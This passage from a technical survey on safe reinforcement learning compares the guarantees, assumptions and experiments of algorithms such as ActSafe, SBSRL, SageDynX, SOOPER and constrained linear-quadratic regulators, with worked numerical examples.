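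The guarantee applies to the policies that the learner could reach in m rounds of such steps if it knew the dynamics to within ε. The final policy earns within ε of the best policy in that set. In the example, changing an action by 1 would take about a thousand rounds, even if every policy along the way kept a slack of 1. The number of episodes required is proportional to

(m + 1)H⁶γβ⁴/ε²,

where H is the episode length. With m = 1,000, ε = 0.5 and two state coordinates, the bound is about 59 billion episodes even without the factor γβ⁴. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, As and colleagues explored for ten episodes.

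The practical version drops the small steps and tests each policy directly against all the models in the current set. This is still safe if the set contains the true dynamics. It may certify policies that no chain of small steps would reach, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Exploring only as much as the task requires

Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if most of them don't affect the best policy. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, seeks reward from the first episode. It runs the certified policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose total uncertainty along the expected path meets a given threshold. This requirement has no effect when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. When no certified policy meets the threshold, the uncertainty about all of them is low enough for the algorithm to stop exploring and choose the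 best.

SBSRL also replaces the maximum over infinitely many models, which is usually impossible to compute, with a maximum over M random functions. It draws these from the Gaussian process before learning starts, using enough that, with high probability, at least one is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics. As data arrive, it clips each function to stay within the confidence intervals. A policy is safe if its cost under every one of the M functions is below a limit that has been lowered slightly to allow for the remaining difference between the closest function and the true dynamics.

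Vignola and colleagues prove that the learner satisfies the true limit in every episode with high probability and stops after a number of episodes of order γ³/ε². Its final policy is within ε of the best policy that a continuous path connects to a policy that was safe from the start, where every policy on the path stays below the limit by the same margin. If the safe policies form two separate groups, the learner may never certify the group that doesn't contain its starting policy.

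*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents SageDynX, an algorithm that controls a system in a single continuous run, without resets. It must keep the system's states and actions within known limits at every step, for every possible disturbance up to a given size. It starts in a region where it can stay safely forever and move between any two points. Outside this region, it always has a plan that leads back under every model in its set. As it collects data, it replans from its current state, so it rarely has to return to the starting region.

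A plan must be safe under every model but only has to reach an uncertain state under one of them. A drone following the plan may end up elsewhere if the true dynamics differ from that model. The proof shows that the drone learns something either way. If it stays close to the predicted path, it measures the dynamics near the uncertain state. If it strays further than noise and small errors could explain, the model must have been substantially wrong somewhere along the way, and the drone has collected data there.

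SageDynX stops exploring when the highest reward that any plan could earn under any plausible model is close enough to the highest reward that the learner can guarantee. If these are 9.8 and 9.5 and the operator tolerates a difference of 0.5, the drone stops, even if it knows nothing about how it would fly in another part of the room. In the worst case, it still has to learn the dynamics everywhere it can safely go, which takes on the order of γ²/ε_c² model updates, where ε_c is the required accuracy. Prajapat and colleagues derive a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors for the squared exponential kernel, but the gap between the bounds is larger for rougher functions.

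The final policy is near-optimal among plans of a fixed length that begin and end in the safe region, keep a small margin from the limits and connect to plans the learner has certified. Because these plans must return to the safe region, the comparison excludes one-way trips out of it, much as SafeMDP's return condition does. The guarantee also assumes the learner already knows the dynamics inside the region to within ε_c.

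### How a learner can stay trapped in its safe set

As with LSVI-NEW, a constrained learner that is optimistic only about reward may not collect the data needed to show that a promising policy is safe. Wendl, As and colleagues therefore distinguish expanding the safe set from ordinary exploration and exploitation in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. Policy A takes a familiar route and earns a reward of 5. Policy B takes a slow route with many stops and could earn at most 4. Policy C takes a fast route and would earn 10, but its pessimistic cost is 2.5, above the limit of 2, because the robot's braking ability is uncertain. Running B would show how quickly the robot can brake. But a learner that only seeks reward among certified policies always chooses A, because even B's optimistic value is lower. It therefore never learns how the robot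 brakes, and it earns 5 less in every episode than it would with C.

ActSafe avoids this by ignoring reward at first. SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, gives each policy's estimated reward a bonus based on the uncertainty the policy would encounter. If the bonus is 2 for B and 0 for A, the robot runs B, learns how it brakes and can then certify C. The bonus shrinks as the uncertainty does.

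SOOPER can also run part of a policy that it can't certify as a whole. It starts with a cautious prior policy, for example from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy afterwards. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action, and otherwise it follows the prior. With a limit of 2 and a cost so far of 0.5, it would accept an action with a pessimistic future cost of 1.4 but not one with 1.6. So whenever it accepts an action, it has enough budget left, on average, to finish the episode with the prior policy.

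For K episodes, Wendl and colleagues give a regret bound of order γ^(7/2)√K, measured against the best of all safe policies, not only those the learner can reach through a chain of safe ones. Unlike the guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL, the bound covers reward during learning as well as the final policy. But doubling γ multiplies the regret bound by about 11 and the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by 128. The bound is sublinear in K only if γ grows more slowly than about K^(1/7), which excludes many rougher functions.

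Several assumptions exclude the trap:

- The dynamics are smooth, with known constants, so data from one route say something about another. If braking on the fast route were unrelated to braking elsewhere, B would not help certify C.
- The prior policy is safe under all the initial models. As the assumption is most naturally read, its true expected cost from any state is also no higher than that of the optimal safe policy.
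- The prior chooses its actions at random from a bell curve over the whole range of actions, and the optimal policy can't concentrate on a single action. The prior therefore sometimes takes actions close to any that the optimal policy would take.
- The optimal safe policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

The third assumption can be much weaker in practice than it sounds. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the prior's actions are centred on −0.5. The prior takes an action between 0.8 and 1 about once in 250 steps if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only about once in 25 billion steps if it is 0.2. A wider spread makes the prior more informative but also harder to keep safe.

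The fourth assumption is stronger than it looks because policies can be mixed, so the optimal safe policy can be strictly below the limit only if no unsafe policy has a higher reward. Wendl and colleagues allow the optimal safe policy to be arbitrarily close to the limit, so for most tasks it makes sense to compare with the best policy under a slightly lower limit. They don't show how the regret bound depends on the difference between the two limits.

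There also seems to be a gap between SOOPER's switching rule and its regret bound. The constraint limits the average cost, but the rule counts the cost incurred so far in the current episode. Suppose a gust of wind causes a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten, whatever the robot does. The expected cost is 1 and the limit is 2, so the optimal policy is safe. But after a gust, SOOPER has exceeded its budget and must follow the prior for the rest of the episode, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly. If the prior collects 0.5 less reward than the optimal policy over the remaining steps, SOOPER loses an average of 0.05 per episode, however long it trains. The regret bound appears to need a further assumption that rules out such cases, for example that the optimal policy stays within the budget in almost every episode.

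The table compares the four guarantees, leaving out constants and treating β² as proportional to γ.

| Method | What the limit applies to | What the learner starts with | Guarantee | What "optimal" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Expected cost of each episode | A set of safe policies | Within ε after about γ³/ε² episodes | Best within m rounds of expansion |
| SageDynX | States and actions at every step | A region it can always return to | Within a multiple of ε after about γ²/ε_c² updates | Best connected plan that returns to the region |
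| SBSRL | Expected cost of each episode | A model for which some policy is safe with slack | Within ε after about γ³/ε² episodes | Best in the connected set, with slack |
| SOOPER | Expected discounted cost of each episode | A safe, randomised prior policy | Regret of about γ^(7/2)√K | Best overall, under the assumptions above |

### Linear systems with quadratic cost

Learning is much easier when the dynamics are linear. In the standard problem of this kind, the linear quadratic regulator, a controller tries to keep a system close to a target without using much effort. For example, let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and u the amount of heating or cooling. Then

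x_{t+1} = a·x_t + h·u_t + w_t,

where a is the share of the difference that remains after one step, h is the strength of the heater and w is noise. At each step, the controller pays q·x² + r·u² for known weights q and r. This control cost takes the place of a negative reward. The safety limit is separate and applies to the temperature itself. For systems with several state variables, such as drones, a and h are matrices.

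The learner doesn't know a or h, and has a single run of T steps. Its regret is its total control cost minus the expected total for a reference controller that knows both. Without a safety limit, the best algorithms have regret of order √T, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The first algorithms to satisfy safety limits at every step, published in 2019 and 2021, had regret bounds of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, average regret per step falls to 0.01 after 10,000 steps at the √T rate and after a million steps at the T^(2/3) rate.

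A rough calculation suggests where the slower rate comes from. If the learner varies its actions at random with variance v, this adds about v per step to the control cost, and after T steps its estimates of a and h have an error e of about 1/√(vT). Without a limit, the error adds only about e² per step, because the controller is close to a minimum. Setting v = 1/√T keeps both increases at √T in total. With a limit, the learner may have to keep a margin from it proportional to e, which adds about e per step. The best choice is then v = T^(−1/3), and the total increase is T^(2/3).

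*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, April 2026) proves regret of order √T for systems with any number of dimensions. Its chance constraint requires that, at each step, a given combination of states and actions stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the state has a normal distribution with mean zero, this is a limit on its variance. For a threshold of 2 and δ = 5%, the variance can be at most 4/1.645², or about 1.48. The algorithm first finds an optimistic target for the variances and covariances of the states and actions. It then moves this target towards that of a controller known to be safe until the highest plausible variance is within the limit. If the upper bounds on the variance are 1.6 for the optimistic target and 1.1 for the safe controller, the optimistic target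 gets a weight of 76%. A linear controller with some random variation can produce the intermediate variance, so the algorithm doesn't have to choose randomly between two controllers. The algorithm changes its target slowly so that the true variance stays close to the target at every step.

This matches the unconstrained rate, but the constraint is weaker than in the earlier work, where the limits had to hold for every sequence of bounded disturbances. With δ = 5%, the state may be beyond the threshold in about 50,000 of a million steps. A much smaller δ would reduce that number, but the regret bound contains an unspecified power of 1/δ. If δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to protect the whole run, the theorem no longer guarantees √T. The theorem therefore leaves open whether √T is possible in several dimensions when the limits must always hold.

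### When safety supplies the exploration

In one dimension, a safety limit can provide some of the data a learner needs. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call this "free exploration".

Suppose a = 1 and h = 1, and the controller always sets u = −0.5x. The expected next state is 0.5x. But it would also be 0.5x if a were 1.5 and h were 2, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two cases. An unconstrained learner has to vary its actions deliberately, which raises its control cost.

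Now suppose that the expected next state must not exceed 1. At x = 3, the usual action would lead to an expected 1.5, so the controller cools harder, with u = −2. The expected next state is then 1 if a and h are both 1, but 0.5 if they are 1.5 and 2. Each time the limit forces the controller to depart from its usual rule, the learner gets evidence that helps it distinguish the effects of a and h. It doesn't need to add extra variation to its actions, so its error after t steps is about 1/√t, and the total performance lost by keeping a margin is about √T.

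This works only if noise pushes the state far enough for the limit to matter. Schiffer and Janson proved regret of order √T for noise that is spread widely enough, and T^(2/3) for a broader class of noise distributions with light tails. In a second paper, Schiffer and Janson (2025) extended the √T rate to the whole broader class. They argue that if the limit often changes the controller's actions, those changes provide enough exploration on their own. If it rarely does, the problem is almost unconstrained, and methods for unconstrained learning work. In the example above, the limit affects the controller only when the state is beyond 2, and noise between −0.9 and 0.9 could never push it beyond 1.8.

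Earlier work measured regret against the best linear controller that always satisfies the limit, which can be a very weak standard. With unbounded noise, the only linear controller that always keeps the expected next state within a fixed range is the one that cancels the current deviation completely. In the example with a = h = 1, this controller sets u = −x, and its average control cost is 2 per step if q, r and the noise variance are also 1. With a very wide limit, a controller that sets u = −0.618x and corrects itself only near the limit would have an average cost of about 1.62. A learner could therefore do worse than this second controller by about 0.38 per step indefinitely and still have no regret under the earlier standard.

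Schiffer and Janson compare their learner with the best controller of this second type, which follows a linear rule except where the limit requires a correction. This is a higher standard, but more complicated safe controllers might do even better. Hutchinson and colleagues compare theirs with the best stable linear controller that satisfies the same chance constraints as the learner. These constraints are less restrictive than requiring the controller always to stay within the limit.

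The limit in Schiffer and Janson's proof applies to the expected next state, so noise can still push the actual temperature beyond it. An operator can allow for this by setting a tighter limit on the expected state. If the noise is normal with variance 1, for example, the expected deviation must stay below about 2.55 to keep the actual deviation below 8 for a million steps with 95% confidence. The gap between the two limits grows very slowly with the length of the run. Both of Schiffer and Janson's papers cover only one-dimensional systems, and Hutchinson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the 2025 approach extends to more dimensions.

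### How much the proofs depend on known constants

The Gaussian-process proofs require the operator to supply a kernel and the norm bound B. As with SafeMDP's constant L, setting B too low is dangerous, because the model set may then exclude the true dynamics. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs similar bounds. The paper recommends overestimating them when they are unknown, which preserves safety but may slow exploration.

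When B dominates β, doubling B multiplies the bound for ActSafe by 16 and the bound for SageDynX by 4. In SBSRL, a larger B mainly increases computing time, because the required number of sampled models grows exponentially with B². With two state coordinates, ten steps, noise of 0.1 and a starting policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, the formula requires at least 25 million models for B = 1 and 76 billion for B = 3. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, though the proof doesn't cover those smaller samples.

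Data can't fully replace the assumption. Measurements can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough, because f might change sharply between the measured inputs. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest adapting the bounds during learning by doubling them when necessary. This could be unsafe if the first guess were too low, since the learner might act on it before the data showed the error.

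The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL also assume normally distributed noise, and their safety margins grow as the noise gets smaller. The proofs compare the distributions of next states under two models. With a lot of noise, these distributions overlap almost completely, so a small error in the model hardly affects expected costs. With little noise, the same error can leave them with little overlap, and the proofs then allow for the worst possible difference in cost.

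SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each step in proportion to the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics. With two state coordinates, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 6.4, noise of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the penalty is about 1,390 times the uncertainty. To keep the total penalty below 0.5, the learner must reduce its uncertainty to about 0.00004, which would take nearly 8 million repeated measurements at a single input. With noise of 0.01, the multiplier would be ten times as large, but each measurement would be ten times as accurate.

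Vignola and colleagues note that they could allow other light-tailed noise by assuming that the dynamics, costs and policies are all smooth. The number of episodes would then grow exponentially with the episode length. SageDynX uses this type of argument, in which a small error at one step may grow by a factor of L at every later step. Over ten steps, the errors add up to at most 10 times the single-step error if L = 1, but 113 times if L = 1.5. Noise accumulates in the same way, so it limits the accuracy that SageDynX can guarantee, however much data it collects. Without noise, the tolerance can be as small as the operator likes.

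The proofs for linear systems don't need a kernel, but they require the system to be exactly linear. Hutchinson and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the covariance of the noise, an upper bound on the size of the unknown matrices, and a stable controller that satisfies the constraints with some slack. Schiffer and Janson assume that the learner knows the whole noise distribution. A thermostat might come close to meeting these conditions. For more complex systems such as robots, the practical versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks and use the disagreement between them as the measure of uncertainty. The safety guarantees then hold only if this disagreement is at least as large as the networks' true error, and the theorems don't include a way to check that.

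## Experiments in simulators and on robots

A worst-case bound can be thousands of times larger than what a learner loses on an ordinary task, so experiments are needed to measure how much reward is lost to caution in practice. A safe learner may collect less reward than an unconstrained one because the task rules out the most rewarding behaviour, because the learner takes longer to find a good policy, or because it settles on a policy more cautious than the constraint requires.

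Suppose the best unconstrained policy averages a reward of 10 per episode, the optimal safe policy averages 8, and a safe learner still averages only 7 after a very long run. The constraint accounts for 2 of the 3 points lost, and excess caution for the other 1. Any further reward lost during training is due to slow learning. Experimenters can separate these amounts only if they can compute the optimal safe policy, which is easy for a small simulated problem and usually impossible for a large one.

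### The price of a constraint and the price of checking it

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) isolated one of these costs in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a noisy reward. At every step, the learner's total expected reward so far had to be at least 95% of what a known baseline arm would have earned.

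The experiment compared three learners. UCB has no constraint and always plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. CUCB chooses an arm the same way, but plays the baseline instead if a pessimistic estimate of its running total would fall below the floor. The third learner works like CUCB, except that the experimenters tell it exactly whether the total would stay above the floor. This learner had almost the same regret as UCB, while CUCB had much more. Nearly all of CUCB's extra regret therefore came from uncertainty about whether it was meeting the constraint, and very little came from the constraint itself.

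The floor has little effect when the learner can check it exactly. If the baseline earns 0.6 per step, the floor rises by 0.57 per step. Each play of the baseline adds 0.03 to the learner's slack, and trying an arm that earns 0.3 uses up 0.27, so nine plays of the baseline make up for one bad trial. Once the learner has found an arm that earns 0.7, about two plays of that arm are enough. UCB tries bad arms less and less often, so the learner soon has more slack than it needs.

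CUCB can't use all of this slack because it has to estimate the amount conservatively. It adds up a pessimistic estimate for each arm, as if the worst case held for every arm at once. With ten arms played equally often, this makes the allowance for error √10, or about three, times as large as a single allowance for the total. Garcelon and colleagues' improved algorithm, CUCB2, subtracts one allowance from the total reward it has received.

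The experiments compared CUCB2 with CUCB on problems with ten arms and a million steps, with the fourth-best arm as the baseline. The reported results come from the problem, out of 70 generated and run 40 times each, in which CUCB2 had the smallest advantage. Even there, CUCB2's tighter estimate alone reduced CUCB's regret by 43%. When UCB's preferred arm fails the test, CUCB2 also plays the most promising arm that passes instead of returning to the baseline at once. That change alone reduced regret by 12%, and the two together reduced it by more than 51%.

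CUCB matches the worst-case lower bound for this problem up to constants, so no one could have predicted from a proof about rates that a better algorithm would have half CUCB's regret. Garcelon and colleagues warn that ranking algorithms by worst-case arguments may be misleading.

Which of the two changes matters more depends on the problem. In a test with 30 arms, each described by 100 features, the better choice of arm reduced regret by 38% on its own and matched the learner that could check the condition exactly. The tighter estimate added little. In a third test, the algorithms recommended jokes to new users, using ratings from a public dataset. The improved algorithm had less than half the regret of the earlier one.

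Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the constraint so that it applied only at regular checkpoints. The longer the interval between checkpoints, the closer the learner's regret came to UCB's. But a difference remained even with a single checkpoint at the end of the run, because the learner still rejected some arms based on pessimistic estimates.

Nobody could build the learner with the exact check, because it in effect has information about arms it has hardly tried. The test also covers only a floor on reward, which the best arm always satisfies. If the limit were on a separate cost, a learner with an exact check would still fall short of the unconstrained optimum whenever the most rewarding policy breaks the limit.

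### A long wait can look like a permanent loss

Li and colleagues tested StepMix and EpsMix, which keep every episode's expected reward above a floor, on random problems with five states, five actions and three steps. They ran each algorithm ten times. Both began by following the baseline, so their expected reward stayed flat at first, then rose to the optimum without falling below the floor. A higher floor delayed the rise, and a better baseline improved performance throughout. An unconstrained learner, BPI-UCBVI, also reached the optimum but fell below the floor in its early episodes. As the theory predicts for this type of constraint, conservatism slowed learning but did not reduce the final reward.

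Replacing the supplied baseline with one extracted from recorded data made little difference. Li and colleagues extracted it from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, a large number for a problem with 75 combinations of state, action and step. With more data, the learners started from a better baseline and reached the optimum sooner.

A second comparison, on problems with four states, two actions and three steps, included DOPE and OptPess-LP, which were designed for general cost limits. DOPE was the first to explore beyond the baseline, but it had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, and its regret grew linearly until the end of the run.

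This looks like a permanent loss of reward only because the run was too short; OptPess-LP has a proven regret bound of order √K. In a problem of this size, the algorithm adds 13β to the estimated cost of each step, or 39β over an episode, where β is the radius of the confidence interval. If the baseline's margin is 0.5, OptPess-LP can't try anything but the baseline until this addition falls below about 0.25. With the intervals described earlier, that takes more than 500,000 visits to each state-action pair at each step, or about four million episodes if the baseline visits the pairs equally often.

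An experiment that ends before four million episodes can't distinguish a learner that would leave its baseline at that point from one that never would. The difference doesn't matter to an operator who can run only 10,000 episodes, because both learners would still be following the baseline when the operator stops.

### Counting accidents

Roderick and colleagues tested their analogy-based learner, ASE, on two tasks in which a wrong move can make an accident unavoidable. One is a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and the learner has to jump between islands to reach a goal. The other is a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces, where some jumps carry the player over an edge.

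They computed the best safe policy for each task and counted the steps at which a learner's action was worth at least 0.01 less than the best safe one. ASE took far fewer such steps than the other safe learners, which included a version of ASE that expands its safe region in every direction and safe versions of two standard methods, R-Max and ε-greedy. R-Max explores every state and action thoroughly, and ε-greedy usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes picks one at random.

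The safe learners never reached a dangerous state. The unconstrained learners did, with these averages:

| Unconstrained learner | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |

MBIE explores only where it might find a better route to the goal. In the island grid, R-Max reached 59 times as many dangerous states as MBIE, although neither had a safety rule. An efficient learner avoids many accidents because it explores less. The number of accidents a safety rule prevents therefore depends heavily on which unconstrained learner the experimenters use as the baseline.

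All the learners received correct analogies, including the unconstrained ones, which would have taken too long to explore without them. An action has similar effects in nearby cells of the island grid, and anywhere on the same type of surface in the platform game. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an analogy is wrong, such as when a patch of ice is more slippery than the ice on which the learner practised.

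The results are averages over five runs, which is too few to establish that accidents are rare. If a learner has no accidents in five independent runs, the data are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an accident in up to 45% of runs. With ten runs, as in the StepMix experiments, the upper limit is 26%. It would take 59 runs without an accident to show that fewer than 5% of runs have one. The theorems guarantee such small probabilities only for the parameter settings they specify. Roderick and colleagues used more practical values for two of ASE's parameters, so the evidence for safety at those values comes from the runs.

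### Separating the three losses in a navigation task

Zuo and colleagues use a navigation task small enough to separate the effects of the constraint from those of learning. A robot starts at the left edge of a 5×5 grid and has 20 steps. It earns an average reward of 0.9 per step at a goal on the right edge and 0.1 elsewhere. Each move has a 5% to 20% chance of going sideways. In the three middle rows, any move that might cross the line between the third and fourth columns exceeds the cost limit, so the robot has to cross in the top or bottom row.

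If moves never went wrong, the direct route would take four moves and earn 14.8, and the shortest safe route would take eight moves and earn 11.6. When moves sometimes go sideways by accident, the optimal safe policy earns 10.48, averaged over the eight grids that Zuo and colleagues generated. If these sideways moves lower the reward by about the same amount per move on both routes, the direct route should earn roughly 14. The constraint would then remove about a quarter of the possible reward, and no learning method could recover that quarter without violating the constraint.

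Comparing the learners' results would give a very different and less reliable answer, because MVP-V, an unconstrained learner, seems to have still been well short of its own optimum. It earned an average of 11.21 over the last 500 of 10,000 episodes, only 0.73 more than the optimal safe policy, which would suggest that the constraint removes about 7% of the reward.

MVP-V is also a poor baseline for learning speed in this case. In the episodes where it earned less reward than the optimal safe policy would have, its shortfall totalled about 34,000, compared with 1,428 for SVAE, the constrained learner. The constraint can't explain all of this difference, because the two algorithms also explore differently. For example, MVP-V updates its model only when the number of visits to a state-action pair has doubled.

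Comparing the same learner with and without a safety rule is a fairer way to measure the rule's effect. Zuo and colleagues gave MVP-V the filter that SVAE uses to rule out actions it has found to be unsafe. MVP-V's losses rose by 37%, to about 46,800, and its total violation did not fall (3,005 with the filter and 2,816 without). As and colleagues, who designed ActSafe, warn that such filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, because the underlying learner doesn't plan how to gather the information the filter needs. SVAE takes the filter into account when it plans, and had a total violation of 1,426.

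SVAE showed no sign of excess caution in the last 500 episodes. It earned 10.55 per episode, slightly more than the optimal safe policy, because it still broke the limit occasionally. Over the whole run, slow learning reduced its reward by 0.14 per episode, or about 1.4% of what the optimal safe policy earns. For this learner and this task, then, giving up the behaviour that the constraint forbids loses far more reward than learning under the constraint does. But SVAE keeps its learning losses low by violating the limit while it learns, which a learner with a zero-violation guarantee can't do.

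SVAE also benefited from tuning that would not be available to a robot in an unfamiliar place. Zuo and colleagues tried 18 settings for each algorithm in 72 runs, then compared the best three in another 12. At 10,000 episodes per run, that is 840,000 episodes of tuning for a learner that then runs for 10,000. They accepted a setting for a filtered learner only if it never ruled out a safe action, which they could check only because they had built the grids. If an operator tuned a learner this way in the real environment, most of the accidents would happen during tuning.

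A separate test shows that a theoretical improvement can matter little in an easy problem. SVAE explores less when observed outcomes vary little. Zuo and colleagues compared it with a version that instead assumes the largest possible variation in what follows each transition. In a two-step task, SVAE made only about one fewer poor choice over 10,000 episodes. Both versions found the best action within a few dozen tries, which left almost no room for improvement.

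### Two ways of mapping Martian terrain

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on a height map of a crater region on Mars, measured from orbit and divided into a 40×40 grid. A cell counted as safe if its slope was below 29 degrees, and about a sixth of the cells were too steep. The rewards were random numbers, and the simulated rover always moved exactly as commanded. Both learners therefore knew the dynamics and had to learn only the slopes and rewards.

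| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations during exploration | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The first row can't be right as it stands. A 40×40 grid has 1,600 cells, and only about 1,330 of them are safe if a sixth are too steep. Either the grid was larger than the paper states, or the number is a count of something other than distinct safe cells.

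If the reward figures are correct, SNO-MDP earned 42% less than CoLSAFE-MDP under the same constraint. The gap seems to come at least partly from excess caution, since a learner that certifies fewer cells has fewer rewarding ones to choose from. Some of the difference in the number of certified states is intentional, because SNO-MDP ran with its early-stopping rule. The comparison also depends on the settings, since Murali and colleagues could not reproduce SNO-MDP's published results with the published settings and had to use others. They don't report the optimal safe reward, so the results don't show how far CoLSAFE-MDP itself fell short of it.

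In the other test, on a 20×20 grid with random rewards and safety values, both learners found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps than SNO-MDP but less computing time. Its updates take the same time however much data it has, while the computing time for SNO-MDP's Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

Which learner is more efficient depends on whether computing time or steps in the environment are more limited. In a simulator, a step takes almost no time or energy, and computing takes up most of the running time. A real rover uses energy to drive and may need minutes for each step, so an algorithm that saves ten seconds of computing but requires several hundred more moves could be slower overall.

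### Larger tasks and neural networks

One version of ActSafe follows its proof closely and models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, and another uses neural networks to handle larger tasks. As and colleagues tested the Gaussian process version on two standard simulated problems, a pendulum and a pole attached to a moving cart. The learner explored for ten episodes and then had to swing the pendulum or pole upright, using only the model it had learned.

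ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that used its average model without allowing for errors did, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores without regard to safety. Plots of the pendulum's movements show that ActSafe covered the permitted states well. But it ended with a lower reward than the other two, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

The version without pessimism is the better comparison for measuring how much pessimism reduces reward, because it explores in the same way and has the same limit. But the difference in reward may arise because ActSafe avoided some safe behaviour, because the other version earned more by breaking the limit, or both. Measuring each contribution would require the reward of the optimal safe policy.

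The larger tasks come from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks released in 2019. A simple robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles, and in these tests its only input was camera images. ActSafe trained multiple neural networks to predict what would happen next, and required a policy to stay within the cost limit according to each of them.

To test ActSafe, As and colleagues ran each task with ten random seeds over several thousand episodes. ActSafe had much lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier learner that also plans with neural-network models, and violated the limit less than the other two safe-learning methods they tested. Its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's, which they suggest may be due to the caution needed to stay safe.

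A lower reward is even harder to interpret in these tasks, because nobody knows the optimal safe reward. In Zuo and colleagues' grid, a learner that matched the optimal safe policy would have earned 0.73 less per episode than MVP-V, and would have looked too cautious on a plot of reward alone. ActSafe's lower reward in Safety Gym could likewise be the most that a safe policy can earn. It could also mean that ActSafe will always fall short of the optimal safe reward, or that it needs more training.

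The safety results also exclude the start of training. A neural network with random weights gives no useful information about danger, so As and colleagues let every learner collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. They compare this warm-up to collecting data on a real robot under supervision. The warm-up made up less than 5% of all the data, so the whole run took more than four million steps. At ten steps per second, a real robot would need more than five hours for the warm-up and more than four and a half days for the whole run. If the robot hit something once in every hundred steps of the warm-up, the safety results would omit 2,000 collisions.

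The warm-up replaces the safe starting policies that ActSafe's theorem assumes, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs. Low costs across ten seeds are evidence that the method works in tasks like these, but they don't bound how often it would fail in others.

### Does exploring for information pay off?

A learner that only seeks reward may never collect the data it needs to certify a better policy. To look for this effect, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a "greedy" learner that pursued reward from the start. They used versions of the three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, where nothing guides the robot towards the goal. ActSafe earned much more reward in all three and exceeded the cost limit only once, in the task of reaching a goal.

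The greedy learner may have failed because it was trapped in its safe set, or because rewards were sparse, which causes trouble even without a constraint. A robot that has never reached the goal has no reward to pursue, whether or not it is allowed to hit obstacles. Attributing the failure to the constraint would also require showing that the same learner succeeds when the constraint is removed.

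A cart-and-pole test, again with sparse rewards, compared ActSafe with more alternatives. The greedy learner and one that initially explored with random actions found no useful policy. A learner that received a bonus for uncertainty on top of its reward found one, but ActSafe did better. SOOPER uses a similar bonus.

The learner that explored randomly was free to behave unsafely at first and still learned a poor model. Random actions tend to cancel out, so the pole mostly hangs near the bottom and the learner gets little data on how it behaves near the top. A safety constraint rules out some informative trials, but taking more risk doesn't automatically produce better information.

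### Physical systems

ActSafe's main experiments use simulated robots. For physical systems, As and colleagues point to an older family of methods based on the SafeOpt algorithm, which they describe as safe during learning and needing remarkably few trials. These methods adjust a few parameters of an existing controller, such as a PID controller, in which three numbers set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

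The method starts from controller settings known to be safe. It runs the system with one setting, measures performance and safety, and judges similar settings by assuming that both change smoothly from one setting to the next. SafeMDP expands its safe region in the same way, except that the points in its region are places where the robot might be rather than settings of the whole controller.

SafeOpt is essentially a bandit method, because it can test any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tested before. Murali and colleagues explain that this makes the problem much easier than in a Markov decision process, where a learner has to travel to a state before it can measure anything there, and then has to be able to get back. SafeOpt also doesn't need to learn where individual actions lead, because each trial measures their combined effect.

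But the approach is hard to extend to controllers with many parameters. If each parameter has 20 possible values, three parameters give 8,000 settings to consider, and ten give about 10 trillion. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters. For this reason, As and colleagues instead learn a model of the dynamics, which lets a learner evaluate a new policy without first testing similar ones on the robot.

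The standard of success is also lower. Even if SafeOpt finds the best safe setting for a drone's PID controller, the drone may fly much worse than it would under the optimal safe policy, because there may be no setting of the controller's three gains that produces that policy. A physical trial can show that the certified region grew and that nothing broke, but not how much reward remained out of reach, since nobody can compute the optimal safe policy for a system whose dynamics are unknown.

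Language-model agents raise a similar difficulty, because the cost of their actions in unfamiliar software is often unknown in advance. The experiments described here don't include such agents. Their learners choose among bandit arms, moves on a grid, motor commands or controller settings, and the experimenters decided beforehand what counts as a cost and how to measure it.
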